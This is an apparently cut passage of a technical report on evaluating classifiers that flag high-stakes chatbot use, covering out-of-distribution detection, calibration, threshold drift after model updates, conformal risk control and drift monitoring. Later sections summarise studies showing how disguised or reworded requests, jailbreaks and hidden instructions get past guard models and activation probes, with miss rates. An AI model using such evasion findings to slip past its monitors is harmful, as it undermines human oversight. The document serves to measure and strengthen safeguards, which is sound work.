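| RoBERTa, a small language model trained on the task | 41.9% | about 0.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted with the list of requests | 14.4% | about 3.5% |

Claude Haiku missed far fewer out-of-scope requests but wrongly rejected many more supported ones. At the same false-positive rate, its lead over RoBERTa would probably be smaller. RoBERTa and the word-based classifier also had out-of-scope examples in their training data, so the benchmark only partly tested their ability to detect unfamiliar requests.

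*SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the best source on miss rates at a fixed false-positive rate. The researchers computed several scores from a language model's activations. They scored a held-out set of supported requests and chose a threshold that only about 5% exceeded. The table shows the share of new texts that three of the scores flagged.

| Supported requests | New texts | Mahalanobis distance | Distance to nearest neighbours | Linear classifier |
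|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | Banking requests | 92% | 67% | 94% |
| 38 kinds of banking request | 39 other kinds of banking request | 18% | 9% | 4% |
| 38 kinds of banking request | The same kinds, paraphrased | 100% | 73% | 13% |

A travel bot can recognise most banking requests as out of scope, but a bot that handles only some banking requests misses 82% to 96% of the others. The linear classifier's 96% miss rate may not be representative, because its AUROC is 0.45 in this test but 0.96 in another of the study's comparisons on banking requests.

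The paraphrases make the distance scores look even worse. Mahalanobis distance flagged all 500 supported requests that a language model had reworded without changing what the customer wanted. It was much more sensitive to changes in style than to changes in purpose.

Softmax and energy scores did no better than chance at detecting unsupported banking requests closely related to the supported ones, with AUROCs of 0.47 and 0.42. To catch 95% of the unsupported requests, a bot using either score would have to reject at least 97% of the supported ones. With travel as the supported domain, it would have to reject 41% of supported requests using softmax and 49% using energy to catch the same share.

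Another of the study's tests also shows that AUROC is a poor guide to misses. The supported texts were posts from internet newsgroups, and the new texts came from a different language task. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.84 but caught none of the new texts at the 5% threshold. Some of the newsgroup posts must have been unusual enough to score above practically all the new texts, which pushed the threshold too high to catch them.

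Out-of-scope requests also become harder to detect as a bot supports more kinds of request. In *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method*, Xu, Kang and Lü (2026) draw two small regions around the training examples of each kind of supported request and reject anything outside all of them. Their method and the seven they compared it with all got worse at detecting out-of-scope requests as the number of supported kinds grew. More regions cover more of the space, so an unsupported request that is similar in meaning to a supported one is more likely to fall inside a region. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) reports a similar effect for prompted language models, which detected out-of-scope requests better when the researchers shortened the list of supported ones. A general-purpose chatbot supports nearly every kind of request, so it has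 no such list.

### High-stakes does not mean unusual

When a conversation with a general-purpose chatbot drifts into high-stakes use, the new messages resemble the closely related banking requests more than they resemble banking questions sent to a travel bot. People routinely ask chatbots about CVs, interviews, mortgages and credit scores. None of the Antwerp manager's eight messages, including the ranking request, would look unusual among those questions.

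If high-stakes conversations are, on average, as unusual as all the others, a detector that flags the most unusual 5% of conversations will catch 5% of the high-stakes ones, which is no better than picking at random. With 100 high-stakes conversations among 100,000, it would flag 5,000 conversations, of which five would be high-stakes. It would catch even fewer if people wrote about hiring and loans in more conventional prose than they use for other topics, which seems plausible. Police case files are probably rarer in chatbot traffic, so novelty detection might do somewhat better on them.

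Most flagged text would be odd for harmless reasons, such as a poem in dialect, a server log or a question about an obscure programming language. Such texts would also raise the threshold, as the strangest newsgroup posts did.

Even a real change of source can be hard to detect when the training data is broad. *AP-OOD* (2026) compared five detection scores on a small language model trained on the Pile, a large and varied collection of text. The new texts came from five sources, including Twitter, 4chan and clinical documents. With one kind of error held at 5%, the other averaged between 56% and 90%, depending on the score.

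In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view for safety in general. They argue that attackers must depart from normal language to exploit a model's weaknesses, so a detector that has learned only what safe prompts look like can catch new kinds of attack. Their detector uses three language models to represent the texts, then compares each prompt with a reference set drawn from about 40,000 safe ones by checking how it is placed among its nearest neighbours.

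On texts that break human resources rules, the detector's AUROC was above 0.99, and it caught 95% of them with a false-positive rate below 1%. These texts came from Kang and colleagues' Poly-Guard, while the safe prompts came from general collections of instructions. The detector may therefore have recognised the topic of human resources, or the style of a language model's writing, rather than anything unusual about misuse in employment. Poly-Guard's own rule-abiding texts would have made a fairer comparison.

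The same detector did much worse on XSTest, with an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.68. This benchmark is designed to check whether alarming words in harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, mislead guard models. Although attackers may often have to write strangely, high-stakes requests can use ordinary language, as when a manager asks for help with a shortlist.

Novelty detection is still useful for a narrow product. A parcel company's bot might handle only tracking and returns, so a request to rank job applicants would be far outside its normal traffic. The company would not have to decide whether such a request was high-stakes, because the bot should decline it either way. In the *SCOPE* tests, the Mahalanobis distance missed only 8% of banking requests sent to a travel bot, at a threshold meant to reject about 5% of travel requests.

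Out-of-distribution detection works least well where high-stakes use is most likely. For example, a bot that schedules job interviews receives messages about candidates all day, so a request to rank the candidates would differ from its usual traffic only about as much as one banking request differs from another.

The company can also use a novelty score to check another classifier. If a conversation is very unlike the high-stakes classifier's training data, the company has less reason to trust a low score from that classifier and can send the conversation to a guard model or a human reviewer. The extra reviews will catch only misses that involve unusual text.

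### Tests on sources the classifier has never seen

A classifier trained on examples of high-stakes use doesn't need those examples to be unusual, but it must work on conversations from people and products its developers never sampled. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much accuracy classifiers lose in that situation, using prompts that attack or misuse language models.

Fomin combined 18 public datasets into about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts included jailbreaks, prompt injections and direct requests for harmful content, while the ordinary ones included office emails and everyday instructions. The classifier was a linear probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. In the usual kind of test, where the probe is trained on some prompts from a dataset and tested on others from the same dataset, its AUROC was 0.997.

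Fomin then used leave-one-dataset-out testing, which has four steps:

1. Remove one dataset completely.
2. Train the probe on all the others.
3. Have it score the dataset that was removed.
4. Repeat this for every dataset and calculate the AUROC from all the scores together.

The AUROC fell to 0.912, probably because the probe had partly learned to recognise the datasets. After Fomin merged two similar datasets, 11 of the remaining 17 were either entirely malicious or entirely ordinary, so identifying a prompt's dataset was often enough to classify it. A separate classifier identified the source dataset from the same activations 89% of the time. Recognising the dataset helps when the test prompts come from familiar datasets, but not when they come from a new one.

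A high-stakes classifier could easily learn the same kind of shortcut. If a company has a language model write all its examples of hiring conversations and takes its ordinary conversations from real users, the classifier may learn to recognise the language model's style. It would then do very well on new examples from the same two sources and badly on hiring conversations with real managers.

Part of the fall in AUROC may come from how it was calculated, because a different probe scored each dataset and the probes' scores may not be on the same scale. But the error rates for individual datasets also rose sharply. At a threshold of 0.5, the probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of Enron emails in the usual test and 17.4% when it had never trained on that dataset. For attempts to extract a secret password, the miss rate rose from 0.5% to 20.6%. The two tests used different samples from each dataset, which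 could explain some of the difference but hardly all of it.

Fomin also gives results at fixed false-positive rates. These too come from probes that had never trained on the dataset in question.

| Type of attack | Missed at 0.4% false positives | Missed at 3.0% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 54% | 36% |
| Jailbreaks | 80% | 44% |
| Instructions hidden in emails and other documents | 80% | 40% |
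| Instructions hidden in the output of software tools | 76% | 12% |
| Attempts to extract secrets | 89% | 46% |

AUROC fell for all four language models that Fomin compared in this way, with the smallest drop from 0.999 to 0.920 and the largest from 0.998 to 0.829. The AUROC of McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes probe fell similarly, from above 0.99 to 0.916, between invented texts and outside test sets.

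Fomin tried seven standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight, and none closed the gap. One removed the patterns in the activations that best identified the source dataset. This made the probe slightly less accurate on new datasets, apparently because some of the same patterns also help identify attacks.

Guard models that write out their reasoning can have the same problem. In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) trained a guard model to write the most innocent and the most harmful interpretation of a prompt before choosing between them. They trained three versions, each on a different dataset of safe and unsafe prompts, and tested each version on all three datasets. Each cell below shows the miss rate, followed by the false-positive rate.

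| Training data | Tested on AEGIS2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 14% / 13% | 16% / 12% | 22% / 3% |
| WildGuardMix | 8% / 38% | 14% / 6% | 12% / 5% |
| ToxicChat | 26% / 13% | 36% / 7% | 10% / 2% |

The version trained on ToxicChat missed 10% of unsafe prompts from that dataset but 36% of those from WildGuardMix. The version trained on WildGuardMix missed few unsafe prompts from AEGIS2.0 but flagged 38% of the safe ones. A new source can therefore raise either error rate, and a company cannot tell in advance which one. Performance doesn't always drop, however. The version trained on AEGIS2.0 did almost as well on WildGuardMix as on its own data.

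Some of these errors may come from differences in labelling rules, since a guard model that had learned one dataset's rule perfectly would still make errors on a dataset whose labellers followed a different one.

Prompted language models have an advantage when the categories themselves change. Rodrigues and Vas trained RoBERTa on 75 of the request types in CLINC150 and then tested it on the other 75. It got none right because it could not output a label missing from its training data. Claude Haiku classified 94% correctly when its prompt listed the new types. A company that rewrote a guard model's instructions to follow a new legal definition would still have to measure the new error rates.

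For high-stakes use, a strict version of Fomin's test would withhold a whole field, for example by training a classifier on hiring and lending and testing it on police work. Nobody appears to have published such a test. In the closest experiment, Fomin withheld entire categories of prompt instead of single datasets. The probe caught 71% of direct harmful requests when Fomin withheld the two datasets of such requests one at a time, but only 45% when both were withheld together.

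## Whether scores and thresholds hold when conditions change

A miss rate describes one classifier, at one threshold, on one set of conversations. If the chatbot's maker replaces the underlying model, or recruiters start using a product that mostly students used before, the old miss rate may no longer apply. Three things can go wrong, and each needs a different fix.

| Failure | Invented example | AUROC | Repair |
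|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong probabilities | Only half of the conversations that score 0.9 are high-stakes | Unchanged | Rescale the scores |
| Threshold in the wrong place | Every score rises, so more ordinary conversations reach the threshold | Unchanged | Choose a new threshold |
| Lost ability to rank | Requests to rank applicants now score below requests for recipes | Falls | Retrain or replace the classifier |

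In the studies below, thresholds often stopped working well while the ranking of conversations barely changed, so a company that checks only the AUROC after an update could easily miss the problem. Wrong probabilities are harmless if the company only compares scores with a threshold it chose by counting errors, but they matter if it relies on the numbers themselves, as in a cascade that sends only conversations that score between 0.3 and 0.7 to a guard model.

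### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of wrong probabilities is the expected calibration error (ECE). A tester sorts the scores into groups, called bins, and compares the average score in each bin with the share of its conversations that are truly high-stakes. The ECE is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its size:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of conversations in the bin) × |average score − share high-stakes|

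Here is the calculation for ten invented predictions in three bins.

| Bin | Scores | High-stakes | Average score | Share high-stakes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.10, 0.20 | 1 of 5 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Middle | 0.50, 0.60 | 1 of 2 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| High | 0.90, 0.95, 0.95 | 2 of 3 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.27 |

The ECE is (5 × 0.10 + 2 × 0.05 + 3 × 0.27) / 10, or about 0.14. Studies of guard models usually compare the model's confidence in its own answer ("safe" or "unsafe") with how often that answer is right, but the arithmetic is the same.

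A low ECE does not show that a classifier is useful, because even perfectly calibrated scores may not separate high-stakes conversations from ordinary ones, as with the identical requests from recruiters and applicants. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) treats ECE as a secondary measure partly for this reason and partly because its value depends on how the tester chooses the bins.

When high-stakes conversations are rare, the ECE can also stay low even if a classifier confidently misses them. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested three prompt-injection detectors. On one set of 60 attacks and 778 ordinary documents, a detector from Meta's Prompt-Guard-2 family had an ECE of 0.062, but its error on the attacks alone was 0.907. Attacks made up only 7% of the texts, so even scoring every attack at zero could have added at most about 0.07 to the ECE. If one conversation in a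 thousand were high-stakes, such misses could add at most 0.001.

In every test with enough misses to measure, the attacks that these detectors missed had an average score of about 0.01 or lower. A cascade, which sends borderline cases to a second classifier, would therefore not have passed them on.

### One temperature for all texts

The simplest repair for wrong probabilities is temperature scaling. It divides the classifier's raw total, z, by a single number, T, before squeezing it into the range from 0 to 1:

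corrected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

A temperature (T) above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5, which corrects overconfidence. With T = 2, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.81, a score of 0.05 becomes 0.19, and a score of 0.5 does not change. Developers choose the T that makes the known labels of a held-out set of texts most probable under the corrected scores. Temperature scaling does not change the order of the scores, so it cannot lower the miss rate at a given false-positive rate.

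A temperature that suits one set of texts may not suit another, because a classifier can be very overconfident on job advertisements and only slightly overconfident on loan questions. Temperature scaling also cannot correct scores that are too low for one kind of conversation. If half of the hiring conversations that score 0.2 are really high-stakes, their score should be 0.5, but any temperature that raises 0.2 to nearly 0.5 also moves all the other scores to nearly 0.5.

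Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, documented the problem in an earlier generation of guard models. They tested nine of them on 12 datasets, and none had an average ECE below 10%. Meta's original Llama-Guard averaged 31.7% on ten language models' replies to jailbreaks, and temperature scaling reduced this only to 29.0%.

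The researchers had chosen that temperature using XSTest, the benchmark that pairs harmless requests containing alarming words with harmful counterparts. On prompts from another dataset, WildGuardMix, the same temperature lowered Llama-Guard's ECE from 28.6% to 26.0%. A temperature chosen with just 100 WildGuardMix texts lowered it to 19.9%. For one of the nine models, MD-Judge, the XSTest temperature instead raised the average ECE on model replies from 11.4% to 14.5%.

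Newer guard models are better calibrated, but only on familiar kinds of text. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports an average ECE of 8.75% for its own guard model, LLaDA-Guard, the lowest in its comparison. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate classifiers in the same study, but their confidence scores were less reliable. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested six public guard models on records of AI agents at work and on written policies that the models had to apply. All six had an ECE above 30% on at least one of the three test sets. The smallest version of Qwen3Guard, for example, had an ECE of 2% to 9% on ordinary prompts and replies but 40% to 49% on the new material.

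Pham and colleagues reduced this error by changing the training. They rewrote 1,000 safety cases in several forms, such as a single prompt, a long conversation and an agent's log. They trained a small guard model to assign high confidence to a case only if it also tended to classify the other forms of that case correctly. The average ECE on the three test sets was 7.9%, compared with 18.5% for temperature scaling and 30.0% with neither method. The average F1 score was between 68 and 70 in all three versions, so the training improved the probabilities but not, noticeably, the classifications. A company could write one hiring decision as a direct request, a slow drift over eight turns and a pasted email thread, though nobody seems to have tried this for high-stakes use.

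Another option is to train a second model to estimate whether the guard model's answer is right, but that estimate has the same weakness. In *CorrectGuard* (2026), the best pairing of a guard model with a second model still had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.206 on datasets withheld from training.

### How an update moves scores past a threshold

A threshold can fail even if the classifier ranks conversations as well as before. Suppose the classifier's scores are raw totals, which can be negative or greater than 1. The scores of ordinary conversations follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and those of high-stakes conversations follow a curve of the same shape with a mean of 3. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of ordinary conversations. An update then shifts every score by the same amount, but the company keeps the old threshold.

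| Change to every score | False-positive rate | Miss rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 25% | 0.98 |
| Up by 1 | 9% | 5% | 0.98 |
| Down by 1 | 0.04% | 63% | 0.98 |

The AUROC is the same in each row because the order of the scores does not change. If the scores move up, reviewers would soon notice nine times as many false alarms. A downward move is harder to notice because the company would just receive fewer flags.

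Activation probes are particularly vulnerable to this whenever the company replaces the chatbot's model. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how far real updates move the scores. They trained probes to detect harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of ordinary prompts. They then replaced the model with its next public version and left the probe and threshold unchanged. They tested 16 public updates of models with up to 9 billion parameters, two of them on a second dataset, for a total of 18 main cases.

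The probe became too strict in 10 cases, where its false-positive rate at least doubled, and too lax in one, where the rate fell by more than half. In the other seven, the rate stayed between those limits. The table shows the two extremes.

| Update | False-positive rate | Miss rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, from the base model to the version that follows instructions | 1.01% → 15.12% | 60% → 21% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
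| Mistral-7B-Instruct, from v0.1 to v0.2 | about 1% → under 0.1% | 26% → 64% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

For every 100,000 ordinary conversations, the first update would raise false alarms from about 1,000 to about 15,000. The second update would more than double the misses. Yet the AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in all 18 cases.

Companies that run chatbots usually replace one finished chat model with another, and rarely go from a base model to one that follows instructions. Nine of the cases are closer to the usual kind of update. Two of those became too strict, one became too lax and six stayed within the limits, whereas eight of the nine cases that started from base models became too strict. But Shire and Kim also presented the prompts differently in the two groups, so the kind of update may not explain the difference. One lax case is too few to estimate how often an update will increase misses.

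The changes mostly followed the pattern in the invented example, but updates altered the spread of the ordinary scores as well as their average. In the second group of cases, Shire and Kim could use the average and spread to account for the new false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in about 90% of 63 measurements at different layers.

Ranking can also get worse when the model is updated. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found that probes largely survived quantisation, which stores a model's weights with less precision to save memory. Fine-tuning often damaged them, with probes for personal data affected most, and Duan recommends testing probes again after any fine-tuning. Duan's criteria flag a probe if its AUROC falls by at least 0.05 or ends below 0.70. Shire and Kim applied these criteria to their 18 cases, and none was flagged.

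A better check is to score stored ordinary prompts with the updated model and count how many reach the old threshold. Across 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer, this check flagged about 94% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had doubled or halved, and wrongly flagged about 11% of the others. A check based on the two AUROC criteria flagged only 2% of the doubled or halved cases.

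### What a new threshold restores

If the false-positive rate has moved, the company can score the same 1,000 stored ordinary prompts with the updated model and set a new threshold that only the top 1% reach. In the nine cases where Shire and Kim report this repair, the average false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. The company doesn't need to label anything new, because the stored prompts are already known to be ordinary.

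The repair does not establish the miss rate, because ordinary prompts do not show where the updated model places high-stakes ones. Across the nine cases, probes with a new threshold missed between 28% and 65% of harmful prompts. In the Mistral case with 15.12% false positives, the miss rate was 60% before the update and 65% with the new threshold. The company would have its old false-alarm rate back, but it would not know that its miss rate was slightly worse unless it also scored labelled harmful prompts.

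The stored prompts must all be ordinary. If ten of the 1,000 are high-stakes and score higher than all the others, they use up the whole 1% allowance, and the new threshold is above every ordinary prompt's score. When Shire and Kim planted ten high-scoring harmful prompts this way, the probes flagged fewer than 2% of harmful prompts. Careless labelling could have a similar effect.

The target false positive rate affects how often a threshold needs repair. When Shire and Kim set thresholds for 5% false positives instead of 1%, 12 of the 18 cases stayed within the limits, up from seven. A company therefore has to run the check at the rate it uses.

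### Conformal risk control

A threshold that flags exactly 1% of the stored texts may, by chance, flag slightly more than 1% of future ones. Conformal risk control is a statistical method that accounts for this. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applies it to whole conversations, where a monitor raises an alarm at the first turn that crosses the threshold.

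The company collects n ordinary conversations, called the calibration set, and counts the number, k, in which at least one turn reaches a proposed threshold. It then uses the lowest threshold for which:

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ the chosen limit

With 999 conversations and a limit of 1%, at most nine may contain an alarm. With fewer than 99 conversations, no useful threshold meets the limit, because even having no conversations with an alarm (k = 0) gives more than 1%. The method works with any classifier and doesn't require the scores to follow a particular distribution.

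The guarantee holds on average. If many companies calibrated this way, their false-positive rates would average no more than 1%, but one company might, by chance, have a rate of 1.5%. Schirmer and colleagues also describe a stricter version, in which the limit holds in, say, 95% of calibrations. This version needs more data. By Gao's formula, a 1% limit would require at least 299 ordinary conversations.

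The same rule can limit misses instead. The company collects high-stakes conversations and lets k be the number the classifier fails to flag. With 99 such conversations and a limit of 10%, the classifier may miss at most nine. A regulator would probably value this guarantee more, but the company then has to accept whatever false-positive rate results. In the earlier example with four score bands, reducing the miss rate to 5% meant flagging 30% of ordinary texts.

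Conformal risk control cannot make a weak classifier better. Schirmer and colleagues tested it, using Llama Guard's scores, on conversations in which people tried to provoke a language model into harmful answers. False alarms stayed within the set limit, but the share of harmful conversations caught levelled off below 80%. On another dataset, with a classifier trained specifically for the task, the monitor caught nearly all the harmful conversations.

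In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) show how large a tradeoff a guarantee can require when a language model gives its score as a number. They used three classifiers to separate phishing and spam from legitimate emails, with a target of 1% false positives. They set one threshold using an ordinary validation set and the other by applying the conformal rule to 2,000 legitimate emails.

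| Classifier | Method | False-positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, a small model trained on the task | Validation set | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| | Conformal | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompted | Validation set | 4.0% | 6.2% |
| | Conformal | 0.8% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | Validation set | 1.5% | 11.3% |
| | Conformal | 0.1% | 43.6% |

BERT produced 1,176 different scores, but Claude used only 11 and GPT-4o only ten, including 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99. A threshold cannot separate emails with the same score, so the conformal rule had to move up to the next score, which for GPT-4o meant missing a third of the phishing and spam. Temperature scaling made no difference for either language model because tied scores stay tied. Averaging three randomly varied answers from GPT-4o gave 105 different scores and a miss rate of 26.8%, with 0.5% false positives. A company that prompts a guard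 model would probably do better to use the probability of "yes" as the score, as described earlier, than to ask the model for a number.

### When future conversations differ from the calibration set

The conformal guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the calibration conversations and the next real one were equally likely to arrive in any order. This roughly holds if the company samples its calibration conversations at random from last week's traffic and nothing changes this week. It fails if the company updates the classifier after calibration or starts selling the chatbot to recruitment agencies. It can also fail from the start if the company finds its high-stakes calibration conversations with a keyword search, which favours obvious cases.

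Bista and colleagues limit how much a guaranteed error rate can rise when the distribution of texts changes. Suppose the old and new distributions of ordinary texts differ by a total variation distance of d, which is the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any set of texts. A guaranteed false-positive rate of 1% then becomes 1% + d. If 5% of ordinary conversations now come from a new group of users, d is at most 0.05, and the guaranteed rate rises to at most 6%. Likewise, if one in five high-stakes conversations is of a new kind, a guaranteed miss rate of 10% can rise to 30%. These are worst cases, but the company cannot rule them out without labelled examples of the new conversations.

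Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a related conformal method, which outputs a set of possible labels that should contain the right one 90% of the time. For four safety classifiers, the sets contained the right label 88–92% of the time before the texts changed. After a language model paraphrased the harmful prompts, this fell to 18–40%. The comparison exaggerates the effect of paraphrasing, because the calibration texts were all harmless and the new ones were all harmful.

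Leong also tried the standard remedy, which gives more weight to calibration texts that resemble the new ones. For three of the four classifiers, every calibration text received the same minimum weight, so the remedy had almost no effect. The classifiers described each text with so many numbers, hundreds or thousands, that the calibration texts and new texts looked completely different. After Leong compressed each description to 32 numbers, the remedy raised the figure for Llama Guard from 56% to 89% on one kind of new text. That test used real jailbreaks instead of paraphrases, and Leong did not repeat it on the other kinds.

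### Watching live traffic for a shift

A company doesn't have labels for live traffic, but it can check whether the distribution of scores changes. Leong's monitor compares the last 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference sample. For every possible score, it calculates the share of each sample below that score, then takes the largest difference between the two shares. If 95% of the reference scores but only 70% of the recent ones are below 0.2, the difference at 0.2 is 25 percentage points. The monitor raises an alarm when the largest difference exceeds a level that is rare in ordinary traffic.

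Leong tested the monitor in 800 runs, with four classifiers and five kinds of change, such as paraphrases and a switch to Singlish. Each run had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 changed ones. The monitor succeeded in 86.8% of runs, meaning it raised an alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream without a change. With a window of 100 scores, the alarm came an average of 39.7 prompts after the change. False alarms occurred in 2% to 10% of the unchanged streams, depending on the classifier.

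Those streams contained one fairly uniform kind of harmless prompt. Leong then tested one of the classifiers on a mix of harmless prompts from five sources, including code, creative writing and longer chats. The false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% because the monitor reacted to changes in topic as well as risk. Setting the alarm threshold with a representative sample of the mix lowered the rate to 2.6%, but Leong did not measure how many real changes in risk the monitor would still detect at that threshold.

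The detection rate is also too optimistic for high-stakes use. In the 800 runs, every prompt after the change was of the new kind, and most were harmful. When Leong simulated a stream in which only some prompts changed, the monitor did not detect the change four times out of five until the new kind made up 20% of traffic. CUSUM, the running-total method described earlier, reached that rate when the share was 4%, after about 930 prompts. However, CUSUM's false alarm rate on mixed traffic was about 7% in one test and close to 100% in another, and Leong could not explain the difference.

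If one conversation in a thousand is high-stakes and that share doubles, only 0.1% of traffic has changed, which is far below either level. Conversations that a classifier confidently misses are even harder to find this way, because their scores look like those of ordinary conversations. An alarm is a good reason to measure the error rates again, but the absence of one is not evidence that the miss rate has stayed the same.

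### What to measure again after each update

An update here means any change that can move the scores: a new chatbot model, a retrained classifier, a rewritten guard-model prompt, or a different way of formatting conversations before scoring them. Bista and colleagues recommend freezing the new version first and calibrating it on texts that played no part in its training or validation. For a high-stakes classifier, a provider would then need to do the following before release:

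1. Score stored ordinary conversations at the old threshold, and count the share with at least one alarm.
2. If that share has moved, choose a new threshold with one part of the stored conversations and check it on another part.
3. Score labelled high-stakes conversations at the threshold that will be in use, and report the miss rate and the detection delay separately for employment, credit and law enforcement.
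4. Recalculate the AUROC on both sets, to find out whether the classifier needs retraining.
5. If any later step relies on the probabilities, measure the calibration error separately for high-stakes and ordinary conversations.
6. Collect a new reference sample for the traffic monitor, because the old scores are no longer comparable.

The third step will probably take the most work. If the classifier misses 20 of 100 labelled employment conversations, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way, so a rise in the true miss rate from 20% to 25% could easily go unnoticed. Scoring the same conversations before and after the update makes the comparison more precise. Credit and law enforcement would each need their own set of labelled conversations.

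A company that uses a guard model instead of a probe still has to repeat these measurements when it replaces the chatbot's model, because the unchanged guard model now classifies replies from a different model. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the calibration error of the same Llama-Guard ranged from 10.5% on replies from Llama 2 to 49.4% on replies from Solar, another language model. The company's stored conversations contain the old chatbot's replies, so it also needs some conversations with the updated one, including high-stakes conversations that the guard model did not flag.

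## Tests against people who try to avoid detection

Users can also change a classifier's miss rate by adapting to it. If the Antwerp manager gets a refusal every time she asks for a ranking, she may start to word her requests differently, and the classifier will then be applied to conversations unlike those in its test.

### Deliberate and unintended concealment

A recruiter or lender has an incentive to hide the purpose of a conversation if a flag leads to a refusal, or if it creates a record that the firm uses the chatbot to select people, since that could bring legal duties. The incentive is stronger when the consequences are greater. Few people would bother to avoid a short on-screen reminder, but an agency that sifts hundreds of applicants a week might work hard to avoid a block.

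Many others hide their purpose without meaning to. Some leave out context, as in the honest requests that even careful readers cannot classify. Others spread one task over several chats. The manager might polish the advertisement in one chat, summarise the CVs in a second and ask for the ranking in a third, only because she closes the window when she goes home each day.

Someone who has merely left out the context and someone who is hiding a purpose can write the same text, but they need different responses. The first will usually supply the context when asked, and won't change their habits when the company improves its classifier. The second may withhold the context, and may change their habits to avoid the improved classifier.

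### How users respond to a classifier

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes the problem as a game between two players. The first publishes a classifier. The second then alters the classifier's input whenever the gain outweighs the money or effort required. In the paper's example, a school predicts pupils' success from the number of books at home, so parents fill the attic with books that nobody reads. For a recruiter, five minutes of rewording might save two hours on a shortlist.

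A test on cooperative users is therefore weak evidence of how well a classifier detects users who adapt to it. Suppose a classifier misses 20% of undisguised high-stakes conversations and 60% of disguised ones. If 5% of high-stakes users disguise their purpose, the overall miss rate is 22%. If the company starts to block flagged requests and half of those users respond with disguises, the miss rate rises to 40%, but a test on cooperative users would still show 20%. Users can also try more than once. If the classifier misses 20% of attempts and its errors are independent, someone who tries three times has a 49% chance of getting through at least once.

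Keeping the classifier secret helps only for a while, because details leak and outsiders can learn from its decisions, as Hardt and colleagues point out. Their theory assumes that users know the classifier perfectly, but *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) argues that real users adapt over many rounds and may imitate one another. If so, the miss rate would rise over the months after launch, which a test at launch would not detect.

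Ordinary writers already respond to detectors in this way. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg, 2026) reports that words associated with language models became much more common in the abstracts of scientific preprints after ChatGPT appeared and then declined, perhaps because writers had learned that readers recognised them. In the paper's mathematical model, a detector can even lead some people to use language models more while editing out the features it penalises. Likewise, a fall in flagged hiring conversations would not prove that fewer recruiters were ranking applicants.

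### Plain and disguised requests to Gemini

The cyberattack study *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* tested the same classifiers on plain and disguised requests to measure how much disguises affect detection. Some disguises were already known and came from public sources, while a language model wrote new ones for the study. The probes' training data included neither kind.

| Classifier | Plain requests missed | Known disguises missed | New disguises missed |
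|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Plain attention probe | 10.0% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Linear probe, plain average | 13.7% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6% | 8.7% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 16.0% | 10.6% | 33.9% |

Judging by the percentages, the selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash each missed 37 of 431 plain requests. With new disguises, the probe missed 183 and Flash missed 89. Flash may have missed fewer partly because it flags more readily, since it wrongly flagged 14% of short, harmless security questions, compared with 7% for the probe.

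Most of the classifiers caught known disguises far more often than new ones. The selected probe did better on known disguises than on plain requests, possibly because a well-known disguise looks suspicious in itself. A company that tests only with published disguises could therefore wrongly conclude that its classifier is robust.

Rewording might have made some requests harmless, and a classifier would be right to let those through. To rule this out, the researchers counted a disguise as successful only if another model judged the chatbot's reply to be harmful. The reply also had to be at least as harmful as the reply a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the plain request.

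Only two of the 16 classifiers missed fewer than 15% of the new disguises, and both flagged at least 70% of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security. A hiring classifier with similar error rates would catch most disguised rankings but would also interrupt most careers advisers.

Developers can train a guard model against new disguises, but someone has to notice them first. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) follows a guard model that the technology company Sangfor put into production in March 2026. Over the next three months, monitoring found threats that the model had missed. The researchers picked six of these and trained a new version of the model in response to each. Three were unfamiliar disguises, and three were topics that the model did not cover.

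### Public and newly written prompts

Guard models can also do worse on new prompts if their training included the old ones or similar ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared the accuracy of public guard models on 1,300 prompts from published collections and 145 written for the study. Accuracy was 6.5 to 57.2 percentage points lower on the new prompts, depending on the model.

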